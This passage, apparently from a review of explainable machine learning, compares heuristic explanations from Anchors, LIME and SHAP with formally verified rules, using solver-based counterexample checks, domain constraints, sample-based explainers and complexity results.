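| Fish | Fins? | 0.195 | −0.055 | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.055 | 0.109 | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.311 | −0.054 | −0.054 | −0.054 |
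| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.029 | −0.044 | **0.029** | −0.044 |

The toad differs from the pit viper on two of these questions. It isn't venomous, which lowers its reptile score, and it has no tail, which raises its amphibian score. The anchor includes hair and teeth, which no tree in the model tests, but not venom or tails.

Hens are an exception too, like toads. A hen has no hair, milk, teeth or fins, and its feathers give "bird" a score of 0.285. The anchor fixes the answers to only two of the seven questions, and the model predicts "reptile" for three of the 32 possible combinations of answers to the other five. With exceptions as ordinary as hens, this rule is unlikely to be 95% precise even by Anchors' own measure. The search probably went wrong here, so the example is better at showing what a counterexample is than how Anchors normally performs.

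A sound rule for the pit viper is longer:

> IF no feathers AND no milk AND backbone AND no fins AND no legs AND tail THEN reptile

Under these conditions, the other six classes score at most −0.054 and reptile scores at least −0.044, so the model predicts "reptile" whether or not the animal is venomous.

### Checking, repairing and trimming a rule

Ignatiev and colleagues built XPlainer, a tool that checks a rule for counterexamples with one query to Z3, a solver that can handle arithmetic as well as logic. XPlainer writes one constraint for each path through each boosted tree, such as "if the animal has a tail, the amphibian tree contributes −0.0547". Further constraints add up the scores for each class and require some other class to score at least as high as the predicted one.

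If the solver finds a counterexample, XPlainer tries to repair the rule with the deletion algorithm. Features that the algorithm tests late are more likely to stay in the rule, because fewer other features remain to guarantee the prediction. XPlainer therefore tests the anchor's own conditions last. For the pit viper, the repair kept the conditions on milk and fins, dropped those on hair and teeth, and added four more. XPlainer tested "venomous" before "tail", so it dropped "venomous" and kept "tail". Testing them in the opposite order would have swapped the two and produced an equally sound rule.

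The repaired rule may not be the sound rule closest to the original. Finding the closest one is much harder, so Ignatiev and colleagues used a method that needs only one query per feature.

If the solver finds no counterexample, the anchor is sound, and XPlainer tries to shorten it by running the deletion algorithm on its conditions. Ignatiev and colleagues call sound rules "pessimistic" if they can be shortened this way and "realistic" if they are already minimal. They call rules with counterexamples "optimistic".

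### Five datasets

They applied this procedure to five datasets. Three came from the original Anchors experiments: adult (whether a person earns more than $50,000), lending (whether a Lending Club loan will turn out bad) and recidivism (whether someone released from a North Carolina prison will reoffend). The other two were compas (criminal defendants' risk of reoffending) and german (whether a person is a good or bad credit risk).

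They used XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, to train a model on 80% of each dataset, with 50 trees per class, each three questions deep. They then generated and checked an anchor for every distinct instance. They did the same for LIME, treating the features it selected as the conditions of a rule. Ignatiev later published corresponding figures for SHAP.

| Dataset | Instances | Anchors: has a counterexample | Anchors: sound but too long | Anchors: sound and minimal | LIME: has a counterexample | SHAP: has a counterexample |
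|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 70.7% |
| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 94.1% | 85.9% |
| Compas | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 71.9% | 60.4% |
| German | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 85.3% | 63.0% |

Over all 15,467 instances, about 64% of the anchors have a counterexample, but that average describes none of the datasets well. Only 0.3% of anchors are sound on the german data, compared with 97% on the lending data.

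The lending model probably depends heavily on one feature. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a very high or very low credit score was enough to determine the prediction of their own model of these data. If one condition determines the prediction, a method that looks for short rules will usually find a sound one. On the other datasets, the prediction depends on more features than Anchors tends to include in its rules. When Anchors errs, it nearly always leaves out a condition that soundness requires.

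LIME and SHAP have fewer counterexamples than Anchors on every dataset except lending. This is surprising, since Ribeiro and colleagues designed Anchors to improve on LIME. However, the comparison favors LIME, which must be given the number of features to select. Ignatiev and colleagues gave it the size of a sound explanation, which on the german data meant about nine features, while Anchors used about two. A rule with more conditions covers fewer inputs, so fewer inputs can contradict it. LIME's and SHAP's feature sets were also more often longer than necessary. On the german data, 37% of SHAP's sets were sufficient for the prediction, but none was minimal.

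Checking a rule took between 0.05 and 0.17 seconds on average on four of the datasets, less than Anchors had needed to find the rule, and 1.3 seconds on the german data. Repairing a rule took under half a second, or about eight seconds on the german data. A bank with a model of this size could therefore check every anchor before showing it to a customer.

### The same kind of rule on real data

Ribeiro and colleagues had reported much better results for three of these datasets. They split each dataset into three parts, trained a model on the first, generated anchors for the instances in the second, and applied each anchor to the rows it covered in the third. They measured how often the model's prediction for those rows matched the rule's. For boosted trees, this precision averaged 96.2% on adult, 94.8% on recidivism and 99.3% on lending. A simulated user who applied LIME's explanations to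 every row, however different from the original instance, predicted the model's output correctly only 81.0%, 71.7% and 79.9% of the time, respectively.

On the recidivism data, anchors are right about 95% of the time, and more than 99% of them have a counterexample. Both can be true because precision is the share of covered inputs that a rule gets right, while the failure rate is the share of rules with at least one counterexample. If each of 100 rules covers 100 people and is wrong about five of them, the average precision is 95% and the failure rate is 100%. A precision threshold of 0.95 allows this.

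The two studies also looked at different inputs. The recidivism data have 15 features. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 32,768 combinations, but the dataset contains only 3,696 distinct ones. A rule with three conditions leaves 12 features free, so it covers at least 4,096 inputs. The solver searches every input the rule covers, including combinations that no prisoner has had, and the rule fails if there is a single exception.

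Real data also contain exceptions to Anchors rules, so strange inputs don't explain all of the failures. In the experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, the average anchor for boosted trees on the adult dataset applied to 9.7% of the unseen rows. In a test set of 5,000 people, a rule with that coverage would apply to 485, and at 96.2% precision it would be wrong for about 18 of them. A solver would count this rule as a failure even if it could search only among those 5,000 people. A high failure rate is therefore roughly what we should expect from anchors that work as intended.

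The two sets of figures also come from different models, so they do not measure the same rules. Ribeiro and colleagues used 400 boosted trees and balanced the data so that the classes were equally common. Ignatiev and colleagues used 50 trees per class.

### Counting the exceptions

A failure rate doesn't measure how common the exceptions are, so Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) counted them in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They explained the predictions of binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all either 1 or −1. These networks are easy to translate into logic because each unit in effect compares a sum of ones and minus ones with a threshold. The sum is always a whole number, so one can round the threshold to a whole number without changing any result. The comparison then becomes a condition on how many signals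 match their weights.

The networks were small, with three internal blocks, an output block and an average of 25 units per layer, but the formulas were large. The lending formula had about 21,000 variables and 80,000 clauses (statements that at least one of several conditions is true), and the recidivism formula had 75,000 variables and 290,000 clauses. The networks were about as accurate as boosted trees, at 82% on adult, 83% on lending and 63% on recidivism.

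Narodytska and colleagues combined each network's formula with an anchor's conditions and a description of the inputs to count. ApproxMC3, a version of the counting program ApproxMC, then estimated how many inputs satisfied the combined formula and how many of those got the predicted class. Dividing the second number by the first gives the rule's precision. They did this for 300 randomly chosen instances from each dataset, with Anchors' threshold at its usual 0.95.

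They also repeated the count close to each instance, because Anchors is supposed to describe a model's local behavior. In that version, an input counted only if it differed from the instance in at most half of the features that the rule left free. Ignatiev gives the averages:

| Dataset | Precision that Anchors reported | Counted over all inputs | Counted near the instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
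| Lending | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Recidivism | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

On the adult dataset, Anchors estimated that about one covered input in a hundred was an exception, but the actual count was one in three. Counting only inputs near the instance reduced the share of exceptions a good deal on adult but only a little on recidivism, so many of the exceptions in recidivism are not far from the person whose prediction was being explained. "Near" is defined loosely, however. If a rule fixes two of adult's 12 features, an input can differ from the instance in five of the other ten and still count as near.

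With the settings used, ApproxMC3 guarantees only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number, with 80% confidence. A ratio of two such counts could be off by a factor of more than three, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a true precision of 0.99 when the counts give 0.67. Narodytska and colleagues rely instead on the program's record in practice. Earlier tests found a typical error of about 4%, and their own preliminary experiments found similar errors. These results are good evidence that a gap as large as the one on the adult dataset is real, though they don't prove it.

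Anchors and the count disagree mainly because they weight the inputs differently. Anchors fills in the free features from real rows of data, so common combinations carry more weight. The count gives every combination equal weight, even a contradictory one such as a husband who has never married. The difference between logic and sampling matters less. Narodytska and colleagues point out that ordinary random sampling could have measured the precision over all inputs very efficiently. They used a counting program because it can also handle restrictions such as "near the instance".

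If Anchors had sampled all combinations of feature values equally, it would have estimated a precision of about 0.67 for many of the adult dataset's rules, rejected them, and kept adding conditions. The study therefore shows that the reported 0.99 is a poor guide to a rule's precision across the whole feature space, though it may still be correct for the inputs Anchors sampled.

### Later comparisons

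Few of the later comparisons between Anchors and exact methods have measured whether the rules were correct. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* did, and found that in most cases heuristic methods such as Anchors did not give sufficient explanations of neural networks. It checked only inputs within a fixed distance of the instance, so the failures can't be due to inputs that look nothing like the original. But a verification program considers every possible pattern of small changes, including patterns that the network gets wrong and that random sampling would almost never produce. Ignatiev notes that counterexamples to explanations are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, so some of the failures may reflect how fragile neural networks are.

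Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, also measured correctness, but by a more lenient standard. An explanation passed if the prediction stayed the same with high probability when the features outside the explanation varied. They studied networks that predict the next step in a business process, such as handling a loan application or a support ticket, using four event logs from banking and IT. Anchors explanations passed less often than those from a network they had trained to explain its own predictions. However, Anchors was applied to an ordinary network, not one designed to be easy to explain, so the result doesn't isolate how well Anchors searches for explanations.

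*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) repeated the correctness test for Anchors, LIME and SHAP on tabular data and got better results after excluding impossible inputs.

Other comparisons concern speed or size. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) notes that two exact methods for tree ensembles run faster than Anchors. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) found an even larger difference for naive Bayes classifiers. Anchors averaged 1.55 seconds per explanation, while their exact algorithm took at most tens of microseconds. They also listed all the minimal sound rules for each instance and checked whether the anchor used the features that appeared most often in those rules. It usually did, but for more than 2,000 instances the anchor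 used none of them. They take this as a reason to trust those anchors less. This test is weaker than a search for counterexamples, because using the common features doesn't determine whether a rule is sound.

*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026), the most recent comparison, covers linear models that can abstain when a prediction is too uncertain. Fernandes and Rocha say they didn't evaluate the explanations' faithfulness because their own method is correct by construction. They measured size and speed on ten datasets, and on most of them the anchors were much shorter than the sound rules.

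Their figures on size nevertheless imply that many anchors were incorrect. On a dataset of credit card transactions, anchors for the predictions that the model did make had an average of 0.19 conditions. Every non-empty anchor has at least one condition, so at least 81% of these anchors must have been empty. An empty rule applies to every input, so it is correct only if the model always gives the same answer. This model doesn't, so all the empty anchors had counterexamples, although nobody ran a solver on them. Fernandes and Rocha explain that one class is so common in these data that the empty rule reaches the precision threshold.

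The anchors for images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8 are harder to excuse. The model declined to answer for three of the 41 images, and all three anchors were empty. An empty anchor implies that the model always declines, but it answered for the other 38 images. Such a rule can hardly be 95% precise on any realistic set of images. Fernandes and Rocha suggest that the sampling works poorly with hundreds of features and falls back on trivial rules. If so, these anchors fail by the method's own standard, and a user who looked only at the rule would have had no warning.

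### How to read a failure rate

*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) uses the XPlainer results as its main evidence that methods like Anchors can mislead decision-makers. The argument starts from Ribeiro and colleagues' description of an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". If that were true, the solver would find no counterexample. Marques-Silva accepts that one can criticize the test for assuming that all inputs are possible, but doubts that excluding impossible ones would make the explanations trustworthy.

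The description he quotes is stronger than what Anchors promises, since the precision threshold allows exceptions. On four of the five datasets, someone who took an anchor to mean "nothing else about this person could have changed the result" would be wrong at least 80% of the time. These failure rates are not evidence against the weaker reading, that "the model usually does this for people like those in the data."

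Exceptions can also make a rule uninformative about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) treats an explanation as informative if knowing it narrows down which model could have produced it. More exactly, the models that fit the explanation must be less able, as a group, to match random labels than the full set of possible models. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is always informative, but one with exceptions is not if the model could be a decision tree of any size. Roughly, such a tree can place the exceptions at whichever inputs one wants to know about.

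However, anchors with exceptions are also informative for trees of limited size. The XPlainer study used such trees, with 50 boosted trees per class and three questions per path. The theorem therefore supports the case for formal methods when we know nothing about the model, but much less when we know its form and size.

A failure rate also counts a rule that is wrong for one input in a million the same as the pit viper rule, which is wrong for 29 of the 32 combinations it leaves open. For someone deciding whether to use a particular rule, the counterexample is often more useful than the rate. The toad, for example, shows that the explanation of the pit viper left out tails and venom. XPlainer can list many counterexamples to the same rule, so a user can see when it fails. If a bank did this for Clive's declined loan, the list might include an applicant like Bessie, with an ordinary job and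 income. Or it might contain only applicants like the 18-year-old with forty years of employment, and the bank would have to decide whether they should count against the rule.

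## Which inputs a rule has to cover

The main objection to checking every input is that many inputs can't occur. The feature space for the adult data includes husbands recorded as female, and for medical data it can include pregnant men. If a rule fails only for such inputs, it is right about everyone the model will ever classify, and the conditions a solver adds to make it sound only make it longer.

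Suppose that in the four-feature model, x1, x2 and x4 are never all 0. This excludes two of the sixteen inputs, (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The second was the only counterexample to "IF x3 = 1 THEN 1", so that rule becomes sound. "IF x1 = 0 THEN 1" also becomes sound, because the model assigns class 1 to inputs with x1 = 0 whenever x2 or x4 is 1, and all the remaining inputs with x1 = 0 meet that condition. The abductive explanations of the instance (0, 0, 1, 1) change from {1, 4} and {3, 4} to {1} and {3}, so feature 4 no longer appears in either explanation, although the model is the same.

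### Soundness under constraints

A domain constraint is a statement of which feature combinations are possible. Write C for the set of inputs that satisfy all the constraints. A rule is sound under the constraints if

> for every x in C: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

The only change from the original definition is that C replaces the full feature space F. Abductive explanations change in the same way.

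Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, arrive at this definition by treating the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs. A rule may cover such inputs, but they do not count for or against it. In practice, one can pretend that the model gives every impossible input the predicted class and run existing programs unchanged. Pretending that it gives them the other class produces the longest rules, because each rule then needs extra conditions to exclude the impossible inputs.

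Constraints are extra lines in the solver's formula. A counterexample to the rule on x3 must have x1, x2 and x4 all equal to 0. The constraint "x1 = 1 or x2 = 1 or x4 = 1" rules this out, so the solver finds no counterexample.

Constraints never lengthen the shortest sound rule. A rule with no counterexample in F has none in C either, so every explanation found without constraints stays sound, and part of it may now be enough. In Gorji and Rubin's example, a company's model shortlists students by the courses they took. One student took probability and artificial intelligence (AI) but not logic, and without constraints the explanation needs all three facts. The university admits students to the AI course only after they have taken probability, so with that constraint the explanation can leave probability out.

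Constraints on the inputs can increase the number of explanations. Gorji and Rubin trained a model to predict from a tic-tac-toe board whether X has won. The model's prediction for one board has 8 explanations without constraints, 11 if no square can hold both an X and an O, and 46 if the players must also take turns.

### Explanations that depend only on a constraint

Some of the new explanations are misleading. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) describes a classifier with two yes/no features that predicts class 1 exactly when f1 = 0. Suppose f1 = 1 and f2 = 0 cannot occur together. Then f2 = 0 implies f1 = 0, so "IF f2 = 0 THEN 1" has no counterexample. The rule therefore counts as an abductive explanation, even though the classifier never uses f2.

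A single prediction can have a great many such explanations. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the classifier uses only the last feature, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when roughly half or more of the others are 1. With 21 features and an input of all 1s, knowing that any ten of the first twenty features are 1 is enough to guarantee the prediction. That gives 184,756 explanations, plus the one that names the feature the classifier uses.

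To solve this problem, Cooper and Amgoud discard an explanation if another sound rule for the same instance covers all the same possible inputs and more. In the two-feature example, f1 = 0 covers two possible inputs and f2 = 0 covers only one of them, so only the explanation with f1 remains. In the larger example, only the explanation with the last feature remains.

This doesn't help if f1 and f2 are always equal, because the two rules then cover the same inputs. Cooper and Amgoud's strictest definition keeps just one of them, and it may be the one that includes the unused feature. Preferring wide coverage can also eliminate shorter rules, which is why Gorji and Rubin don't require it. For one patient in their head-injury data, they return both an explanation with three conditions and one with four that covers more patients.

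Excluding impossible inputs takes little extra computing, but comparing coverage takes much more. A program has to show that no wider rule is sound, and testing each wider rule requires a search for counterexamples. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this check is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than any problem a solver can settle in one query.

### Learning constraints from data

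Gorji and Rubin assume that somebody already knows the constraints. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, by Jinqiang Yu and four co-authors, presents a program that learns them from the training data. The program removes the class column and treats each feature in turn as the class. It then searches for short rules that predict that feature's value from the other features with no exceptions in the data.

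For example, the program learns from six rows of the adult data that husbands are married and that married men are husbands. The second rule also implies that a man who isn't a husband isn't married, so the program doesn't list that separately. Leaving out such equivalent rules saves a lot of work, because a rule that links five feature values can be rewritten in five ways.

The team used 24 public datasets in 62 versions, which differed in how they cut numeric features into intervals. On each version they trained a decision list (a series of if-then rules applied in order), boosted trees and a binarized neural network. The learned constraints held for more than 99% of unseen rows on average.

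The team then checked explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchors, first against all of feature space and then only against inputs that satisfy the learned constraints. The table shows the share of explanations without a counterexample in each check.

| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
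| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

The objection about impossible inputs is largely right, because about two thirds of the anchors that failed the first check failed only on inputs that the constraints exclude. But even with the constraints, 26% to 30% of all anchors have a counterexample, as do 5% to 8% of SHAP's explanations and 39% to 69% of LIME's.

These remaining failure rates could be too high, because the program may have missed some constraints, leaving impossible cases among the counterexamples. They could also be too low, because it may have learned false constraints that made the check skip real people.

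SHAP's lead is also less impressive than it looks, because the team treated every feature whose score favored the prediction as part of SHAP's explanation, and longer lists of features have fewer counterexamples. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods were much longer than necessary.

Exact rules became shorter, often much shorter. The next table gives the average number of features in the shortest sound rule for four of the datasets.

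| Dataset | Boosted trees, no constraints | Boosted trees, with constraints | Networks, no constraints | Networks, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Compas | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Lending | 2.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Recidivism | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

In the most extreme case, a rule for a network shrank from 17 features to 2. Computing time hardly changed for boosted trees and fell for the other two kinds of model.

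Contrastive explanations became longer when constraints ruled out impossible inputs. Suppose a model predicts a high income for anyone married and a low income for any other man whose relationship isn't "husband". For a separated man whose relationship is "not in family", changing his marital status to "married" is enough to change the prediction. But if a constraint requires every man who is "not in family" to be separated, his relationship has to change as well. For boosted trees on the adult data, the average size of the smallest contrastive explanation rose from 1.1 features to 2.1 with constraints.

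### A guarantee that depends on the constraints

A defender of exhaustive checking can reply that learned constraints are uncertain, since the training data may contain no exception to a constraint merely because exceptions are rare. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* concedes that nobody can guarantee that the learned constraints hold throughout feature space. A rule that is sound under these constraints is guaranteed to have no exceptions only if the constraints are true.

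An accuracy of 99% is less reassuring when there are many constraints. The program learned about 2,000 per dataset on average. If 2,000 constraints each hold for 99% of new people, the average new person violates 20 of them. We can't tell from the accuracy of individual constraints whether a few unusual people account for all the violations or nearly everyone violates a few constraints.

Constraints that people write down can be false too. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) uses bank data with constraints that earlier researchers had proposed. One of these constraints is that students are unmarried and under 35, but some students are married, and some are 35 or older.

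New people can violate the constraints, but this has a limited effect because a rule usually doesn't depend on all of them. The program from *Eliminating The Impossible* can remove constraints one at a time, test whether the rule is still sound, and report the ones the rule depends on. If a rule depends on three constraints and each holds for 99% of new people, at most 3% of new people violate at least one of them.

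A bank can also check whether a new applicant satisfies those three constraints and the rule's conditions. If so, the prediction is certain. With a 95% anchor, the bank can't check in this way whether the rule holds for a particular applicant.

A rule can hold even if the constraint used to shorten it is false. For the separated man, the constraint that men who are "not in family" are separated makes it possible to remove his marital status from the explanation, leaving "male" and "not in family". Bachelors violate the constraint, but the model predicts a low income for them too, because they are unmarried. Only a married man recorded as "not in family" would be a counterexample to the rule.

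### Sampling only possible inputs

LIME, SHAP and Anchors have no built-in way to use constraints, but one can change how they sample. Shrotri and colleagues built CLIME, a version of LIME that lets the user write constraints as a logical formula. A program then draws inputs that satisfy the formula, each with equal or nearly equal probability, and CLIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for these inputs.

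The task on the bank data is to predict whether a client will open a term deposit. Three features describe the bank's earlier contacts with the client: how many there were, how long ago the last one was, and how it turned out. The constraints link these features, since a client with no earlier contacts has no date or outcome. Without constraints, all three were among the five most important features. Adding the constraints kept the time since the last contact in the top five but replaced the other two with different features.

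Shrotri and colleagues acknowledge that a user can't tell from the two lists which is better. So they also estimate, within a stated margin of error, how often the linear model agrees with the classifier on inputs that satisfy the constraints. The same sampler could keep Anchors from testing its rules on inputs that violate the constraints, such as female husbands.

Realistic samples also protect against dishonest model owners. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can discriminate against real people but give unbiased predictions on the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so its explanations look harmless. Shrotri and colleagues write that constraints can be used to detect and foil such attacks.

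### Unlikely inputs

Many inputs are possible but rare. Excluding them is risky because they can become common when the population changes. If the share of inputs with x4 = 0 rises from one in ten, as in the tilted distribution, to nine in ten, the precision of "IF x3 = 1 THEN 1" falls from 0.975 to 0.775. The sound rule, which adds the condition x4 = 1, stays correct on every input it covers but covers fewer inputs.

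Probability gives no protection when someone chooses the input deliberately. Suppose class 1 means that a bank blocks a payment as fraudulent, and x3 = 1 means that the payment goes abroad. A fraudster who finds the exception can send every payment abroad with x1, x2 and x4 all equal to 0. The rule predicts that the bank will block these payments, but the model lets all of them through, however rare such payments were before.

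Learned constraints are especially unsafe here. If no past payment had x1, x2 and x4 all equal to 0, the program would learn a constraint that rules out such payments, and the solver would then exclude the input that the fraudster uses. Even an input that lists a husband as female is possible if an online form accepts it.

A constraint is safe against such people only if something enforces it. In the head-injury data of Gorji and Rubin, seven yes/no columns represent a patient's age group, and the software always sets exactly one of them to 1, so nobody can violate that constraint by filling in a form. A bank could enforce other constraints just as reliably by rejecting applications that violate them before they reach the model.

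### Rules checked only against a sample

The most drastic way to limit the inputs is to count only those in a sample, such as the training data. A rule must then have no counterexample in the sample, but nobody checks it on other inputs. Cooper and Amgoud point out that this amounts to an artificial constraint that no input outside the sample is possible. Some researchers instead count every input within a set distance of the instance.

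The method needs only the model's predictions for the sample, so it works for any model. It is also fast. With m rows and n features, the time needed is proportional to m × n for checking a rule and m × n² for finding a minimal one. Marques-Silva includes the method among the rigorous approaches but adds that it is "not without drawbacks".

A rule that is sound throughout feature space always passes the sample test, but a false rule can also pass until new data include a counterexample. Suppose a sample contains only the inputs (0, 0) with class 0 and (0, 1) with class 1. The minimal explanation of the first is f2 = 0. Adding the input (1, 0) with class 1 makes that explanation fail, and the new one needs both features. *Non-Monotonic Explanation Functions* (Amgoud, 2021) identifies this sensitivity to new data as a basic property of explanations generated from part of feature space, including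 those from Anchors and LIME.

False rules can also contradict each other. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that separates mammals from other animals. The explanation for classifying a mouse as a mammal is that it feeds its young on milk, and the explanation for classifying an eagle as a non-mammal is that it lays eggs. Both rules apply to the platypus, so at least one must be wrong about it. A sample without a platypus would not reveal this conflict.

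Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023), in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, call a method coherent if its explanations for different classes can never apply to the same input. Coherence rules out giving the same reason for two classes, which they consider clearly unreasonable. It also rules out giving different reasons for two classes if one person could satisfy both. In their loan example, an age of at most 45 explains one customer's decision, and a salary of at most $50,000 explains the opposite decision for another customer. A 30-year-old who earns $40,000 fits both explanations.

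Sample-based rules for two different classes can't have the same conditions if they come from the same sample, because any declined customer in the sample who met the conditions for "approve" would be a counterexample. Anchors doesn't guarantee this for text, because it draws a separate sample around each instance. Rules with different conditions can still conflict, even if they come from the same sample.

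### Why no sample-based method has every desirable property

Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier prove that if sample-based explanations have to be minimal, no method can be coherent and also explain every instance. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, show why with a sample of three inputs:

| f1 | f2 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
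| 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only the input with class 0 has f2 = 1, so "f2 = 1" is enough to explain it. "f1 = 0" isn't enough, because the input with class 2 meets it too, and using both conditions wouldn't be minimal. For the same reasons, the only minimal explanation of the input with class 1 is "f1 = 1". But the input (1, 1), which isn't in the sample, meets the conditions of both rules, so at least one rule is false whatever class the model gives it. A method can avoid this conflict only by leaving one of the inputs unexplained or by adding an unnecessary condition.

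A better search can't remove this problem, because it isn't specific to any one algorithm. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, had already found that a family of methods modeled on Anchors and LIME violates a condition that prevents incorrect explanations. The three-input proof shows that a method can produce conflicting rules even if it allows no exceptions in its sample. The proof doesn't describe Anchors exactly, since Anchors allows exceptions and doesn't guarantee minimal rules.

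If a method gives up coherence, everyone gets a short explanation, but some explanations conflict. In the zoo data, which cover 101 animals, "gives milk" is enough to explain why an antelope is a mammal, and "has feathers" is enough to explain why a crow is a bird. These explanations conflict on inputs in feature space that have both features, although no animal in the data does.

A method can keep its rules short and free of conflict if it leaves some inputs unexplained. The method of Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier treats each minimal rule as an argument for a class. Two arguments attack each other if they support different classes and some input could meet the conditions of both. The method then selects sets of arguments that don't attack each other. In an example with seven inputs and eight rules, the best such sets explain six inputs and leave the seventh without an explanation, which would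 be a problem for a bank that has to give every customer a reason for its decision.

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui prefer to give up minimality, because the law may entitle everyone to an explanation and those explanations shouldn't be wrong. One of their methods keeps only rules that conflict with no other rule that passes the sample test. This removes the conflict between the milk and feathers rules, but the antelope's explanation then needs 14 of the 16 features, including that it isn't venomous and doesn't live in water.

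Another method gives much shorter explanations. It builds a decision tree that agrees with the model on every input in the sample, then computes sound rules for the tree. Such a tree always exists. The rules can't conflict, because they are all sound for the same classifier. For example, the rule for the antelope is that an animal that gives milk is a mammal, and the rule for the crow is that an animal that has feathers and doesn't give milk is a bird.

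These rules are sound for the tree, but the tree may differ from the model on any input outside the sample. If the model classifies a feathered animal that gives milk as a bird, the antelope's rule is false for the model, even though it doesn't conflict with any other rule. Coherence only ensures that the explanations could all be true of some classifier.

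## Whether exact rules can be computed for the models in use

Proving that a rule holds for all of a model's predictions, not just a sample, usually requires translating the model's internals into logic and waiting for a solver to finish. Anchors needs only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, so the same program can explain a decision tree, a translation system or Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters.

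This is a strong practical argument for sampling, because a bank's customers can't look inside its model, and neither can the bank if it rents the model from a supplier. Even with full access, each kind of model needs its own translation. *Extending XReason* (2025), for example, develops one for LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees.

One way around the problem is to train a simpler model that imitates the original and compute sound rules for the simpler model. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that the soundness guarantee may not hold for the original.

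In a few cases, queries alone are enough for a proof. A model with 20 yes/no features has only about a million inputs, so a program can try them all. Monotonic classifiers, which never move to a lower class when a feature's value rises, are even easier to check. For example, a monotonic loan model never declines someone for having a higher income. To check a rule, a program holds the rule's features fixed and runs the model twice, once with every other feature at its lowest value and once with every other feature at its highest. If both runs give the predicted class, so does every input in between. This method requires knowing that the model is monotonic, which a sample of queries can't establish for a large model.

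### Models with fast algorithms

Marques-Silva sorts model families by how hard it is to compute one abductive explanation. Decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic classifiers are in the easy group, where the computation takes at most polynomial time.

For a decision tree, a rule is sound if it contradicts every path that ends in a different class. Two paths in the four-feature tree end in class 0. One requires x1 = 1 and x3 = 0, and the other requires x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x4 = 0. The rule "IF x3 = 1 AND x4 = 1 THEN 1" contradicts both, so it has no counterexample. To check this, a program only has to read through the paths, however many inputs there are.

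Linear models are so simple that even the smallest sound rule is easy to find. Fernandes and Rocha start from the worst case, in which every feature takes the value that pushes the total furthest toward the other class. Fixing a feature at its real value moves the total back toward the predicted class. They add features to the rule in order of how far each moves the total, largest first, until even the worst case for the remaining features gives the predicted class.

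The linear model from earlier has weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1 and a threshold of 5, and the instance is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The lowest possible total is −4. Fixing the first feature raises this minimum to 1, also fixing the third raises it to 4, and also fixing the fourth raises it to 6, which is above the threshold. The smallest sound rule has three features, because no pair raises the minimum above 4.

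Exact rules can be computed in milliseconds. On 784-pixel images of the digits 3 and 8, Fernandes and Rocha's method took an average of 23 milliseconds to explain each classified image, while Anchors took 258 seconds. On forest data with 54 features, the times were 2 milliseconds and 35 seconds.

The same sorting would work for neural additive models, the subject of *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026). These models pass each feature through its own small network and add up the outputs. Once we know each network's lowest and highest output, the rest is the same as for a linear model.

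### Random forests and boosted trees

An input follows one path to a leaf in each tree of a random forest, and it contradicts the forest's prediction if the trees' combined votes select a different class. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although many are impossible because their conditions conflict.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that most kinds of explanation can be computed in polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed. But the running time grows like mᵏ for k trees of size m, so this is practical only for a handful of trees.

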